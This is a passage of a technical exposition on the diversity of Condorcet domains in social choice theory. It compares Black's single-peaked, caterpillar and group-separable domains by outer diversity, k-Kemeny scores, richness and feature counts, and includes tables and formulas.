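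We can see why the caterpillar domain does so well by looking for its nearest ranking to a random voter's. We take the alternatives in the order they split off and move each to the top or bottom of the places still open, whichever is closer. With q places open, each move takes about q/4 swaps on average. In Black's domain, one of the two ends of the remaining axis has to go to the bottom, however much the voter likes it. Moving a particular end there takes about q/2 swaps on average. We can first move the end that needs fewer swaps, but the other end must also go to the bottom of the remaining places later, unless it becomes the favourite.

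The same restriction explains why Black's domain does better on abundance. Abundance is measured on each small subset of alternatives separately, while for outer diversity one ranking has to fit all of a voter's preferences at once. With eight alternatives, two of the domain's rankings put 1 above 3 and two put 8 above 6, so both orders count towards abundance. But no ranking in the domain does both, although a quarter of all possible rankings do.

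The domains also differ in how similar their rankings are to one another. Any ranking of eight alternatives has seven neighbours, one for each swap of adjacent alternatives. For a ranking in Black's domain, an average of four of these neighbours also belong to the domain, so many of its rankings differ only slightly. A ranking in the caterpillar domain has only one neighbour in its domain.

Packing cannot be the whole explanation, because four of the seven neighbours also belong to the domain in the balanced case. But a group-separable domain is evenly spread, meaning that each of its rankings is the nearest one to an equal share of all rankings. In Black's domain, the axis and its reverse are nearest to the largest shares, and most of the rankings between them are nearest to small shares. This already happens with three alternatives, where the missing rankings acb and cab are closest to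 abc and cba respectively.

### All maximal domains on six alternatives

Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, later extended the comparison to all 256,895 maximal Condorcet domains on six alternatives, using the list by Akello-Egwel and colleagues. The average score was 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Black's domain scored slightly above average, at 0.505. The caterpillar domain scored highest, at 0.649, more than seven standard deviations above the average. Fishburn's domain, which is the largest and has 45 rankings, scored 0.538.

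A domain's score correlated fairly weakly with its number of rankings (0.345) and much more strongly with its number of never-middle conditions (0.714). Group-separable domains satisfy a never-middle condition on every set of three alternatives, while Black's domain satisfies none.

Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that connectedness may explain this. On up to seven alternatives, the maximal domains that use only never-first and never-last conditions are exactly those connected by swaps of neighbouring alternatives. A connected domain may be confined to a smaller region of the space of rankings than a disconnected one of the same size. Connectedness is also one of the three conditions that Puppe used to single out Black's domain, so a property that makes the domain natural may limit how much of the space it covers. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and Fishburn's connected domain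 on four alternatives scores as well as the disconnected one with two blocs.

Black's domain had the highest score of the 40 maximal Arrow's single-peaked domains on six alternatives, and also of those on seven. On four alternatives, it ties with the domain with the donor's offer, as both need 26 swaps in total. Nobody has proved that Black's domain scores highest on more than seven alternatives, and checking is difficult because there is no efficient way to generate all the Arrow's single-peaked domains.

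### What happens on longer lists

For the caterpillar domain, Faliszewski and colleagues proved an exact formula:

outer diversity = 1/2 + 1/(n−1) − (H(n) − H(m)/2) / (n(n−1))

Here H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and m is n/2 rounded down. The score approaches 1/2 as n grows. The table compares it with the score of Black's domain, which at 1,000 alternatives is an estimate from random rankings.

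| Alternatives | Caterpillar | Black's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.722 | 0.639 |
| 6 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| 8 | 0.613 | 0.432 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | about 0.039 |

Faliszewski and colleagues also proved that the scores of balanced group-separable domains and single-crossing domains fall to zero. The result for single-crossing domains follows from their size, because the score falls to zero for any domain whose number of rankings grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Black's domain grows faster than that, so this proof does not cover it. They expect its score to fall to zero too, but had no proof.

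When we build the nearest single-peaked ranking from the bottom up, we can remove an alternative from either end of the axis at each step, but we cannot skip any. On a very long axis, a random voter likes about as many alternatives as they dislike in any long stretch, so the choice of end makes little difference. We therefore expect each step to still take close to q/2 swaps.

The caterpillar domain is also only conjectured to have the highest score of all Condorcet domains for every n. The calculations confirm this for six alternatives and show that no group-separable domain on up to 100 alternatives scores higher.

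Scores can be much higher if a group needs only a Condorcet winner rather than a full ranking without cycles. For example, when every road runs from one market town to a village, the road map is a tree. With n places on the map, the rankings that are single-peaked on this tree have an outer diversity of 1 − 2/n + 4/n², which is about 0.81 for eight places and approaches 1 as n grows.

### How easily the rankings form groups

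Inner diversity measures how hard it is to sort the rankings inside the domain into groups of similar ones, without considering rankings outside it. In *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026) choose k rankings as centres and add up the swap distances from every ranking in the domain to its nearest centre. The smallest possible total is the k-Kemeny score. A high score means that even the best k centres represent the domain badly.

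With eight alternatives and one centre, the rankings in Black's domain are on average about 5.5 swaps from the best centre. One such centre is 45362718, which starts in the middle of the axis and works outwards. In both group-separable domains, the average is 14 swaps for any centre, because these domains contain the reverse of each of their rankings, and if a ranking is x swaps from the centre, its reverse is 28 − x swaps away. Black's domain contains only one pair of rankings that are the reverse of each other.

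The average distance from the best centre can distinguish domains that have the same outer diversity. With three alternatives, every cycle-free domain with four rankings has an outer diversity of 7/9, but the average distance is 1 swap in Black's domain and 1.5 swaps in a group-separable one.

Faliszewski and colleagues compared nine domains on eight alternatives, using one to eight centres. They counted a domain as more diverse than another if its scores, divided by its number of rankings, were at least as high for every number of centres, and used judgement in some unclear cases. The caterpillar domain came first. Black's came seventh, below the balanced group-separable domain and above only the single-crossing domains and those based on distances along a line. Ranking by outer diversity gives the same order for these five, except that it slightly separates the last two.

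Most of these scores are approximate because finding the best two centres is NP-hard, even for single-peaked profiles. The researchers instead used a search that repeatedly replaces one centre with a better one.

The result for a group of voters also depends on how we sample their rankings. Samples from Conitzer's method, which picks the favourite first, were further from the best single centre than samples in which all single-peaked rankings were equally likely. With two or more centres, the second kind of sample was harder to group.

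### How far down every alternative can go

Markström and colleagues define a domain's richness as the largest number r such that every alternative takes each of the ranks from 1 to r in at least one ranking. A richness of at least 1 means that every alternative can be somebody's favourite.

In Black's domain with n alternatives, the alternative at position x on the axis can rank as low as the larger of x and n − x + 1, which are its positions counted from each end. For eight alternatives, the lowest possible ranks along the axis are 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so every alternative can take any of the top five ranks and the richness is 5. In general, the richness is n/2 + 1, with n/2 rounded down.

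No Arrow's single-peaked domain is richer than Black's. If three alternatives had the same lowest possible rank, each would sometimes come last among the three, because the other two would be above it whenever it took that rank. Arrow's condition forbids this, so at most two alternatives can share a lowest rank. With eight alternatives, the lowest ranks are therefore at best 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5, which limits richness to 5. Of the 17,024 types of maximal Arrow's single-peaked domain on eight alternatives, 36 reach this limit, including Black's.

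Other Condorcet domains can have a higher richness than Black's. Markström and colleagues found a maximum of 4 for four, five and six alternatives, while Black's domain has 3, 3 and 4 respectively. The balanced group-separable domain on eight alternatives has a richness of 8, because three successive splits each put an alternative in the upper or lower half, so every alternative can take every rank.

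The caterpillar domain has a richness of only 1, although it leads on outer and inner diversity. The first alternative to split off always comes first or last, so it can never be second. A random voter may have to move this alternative up to three places, but can then keep the others quite close to their original order. Richness depends entirely on the most restricted alternative, while outer diversity averages over the whole ranking.

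### Choosing what to count

Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, show how much such verdicts depend on which features of a ranking we count. They describe eight models, each with its own list of features, such as placing a particular alternative first or ranking one alternative above another. A set's score is the total weight of the features that at least one of its rankings has.

For example, suppose a group holds the rankings abc, acb and cab, and a new member holds cba. If we count favourites, the new member adds nothing, since someone already ranks c first. If we count pairs, the group becomes more diverse, because nobody else prefers b to a. If we count complete rankings, any new ranking adds to diversity.

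Which of two groups is more diverse can also depend on the model. The rankings abc and cba include both orders of every pair, but b is second in both, so they include only five combinations of an alternative and a rank. The rankings abc and bca include six such combinations, but both put b above c, so they include only five of the six ordered pairs. Both groups are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c.

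Ammann and Puppe study sets of rankings in general and do not score particular domains. If we apply five of their models to the three domains of 128 rankings and give every feature equal weight, we get these counts:

| Feature | Number possible | Black's | Caterpillar | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain alternative comes first | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One alternative ranks above another | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
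| An alternative takes a certain rank | 64 | 52 | 52 | 64 |
| A certain set makes up the top one to seven | 254 | 35 | 254 | 42 |
| The complete ranking | 40,320 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The three domains tie on the number of favourites, ordered pairs and complete rankings. Counting pairs is an especially weak test, because any ranking and its reverse together contain all 56. The balanced domain does best on the count of ranks.

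With three alternatives, Sen's condition means that any domain with the full count of nine ranks allows majority cycles. Condorcet's rankings abc, bca and cab form one of the smallest sets that reach nine.

The sets that can appear at the top of a ranking distinguish the three domains most clearly, and give the same order as outer diversity. In Black's domain, the top t alternatives must form an unbroken stretch of the axis. In the caterpillar domain, any set can be on top, because as alternatives split off, we can place the set's members at the top and the others at the bottom.

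All these counts treat a feature as present whether one ranking has it or a hundred do, which Ammann and Puppe call a major limitation. The complete absence of a feature is a firmer restriction, because adding voters from the same domain cannot supply it. Suppose a council asks each member to shortlist their top four of eight budgets. There are 70 possible shortlists, but members with single-peaked preferences can submit only five of them.
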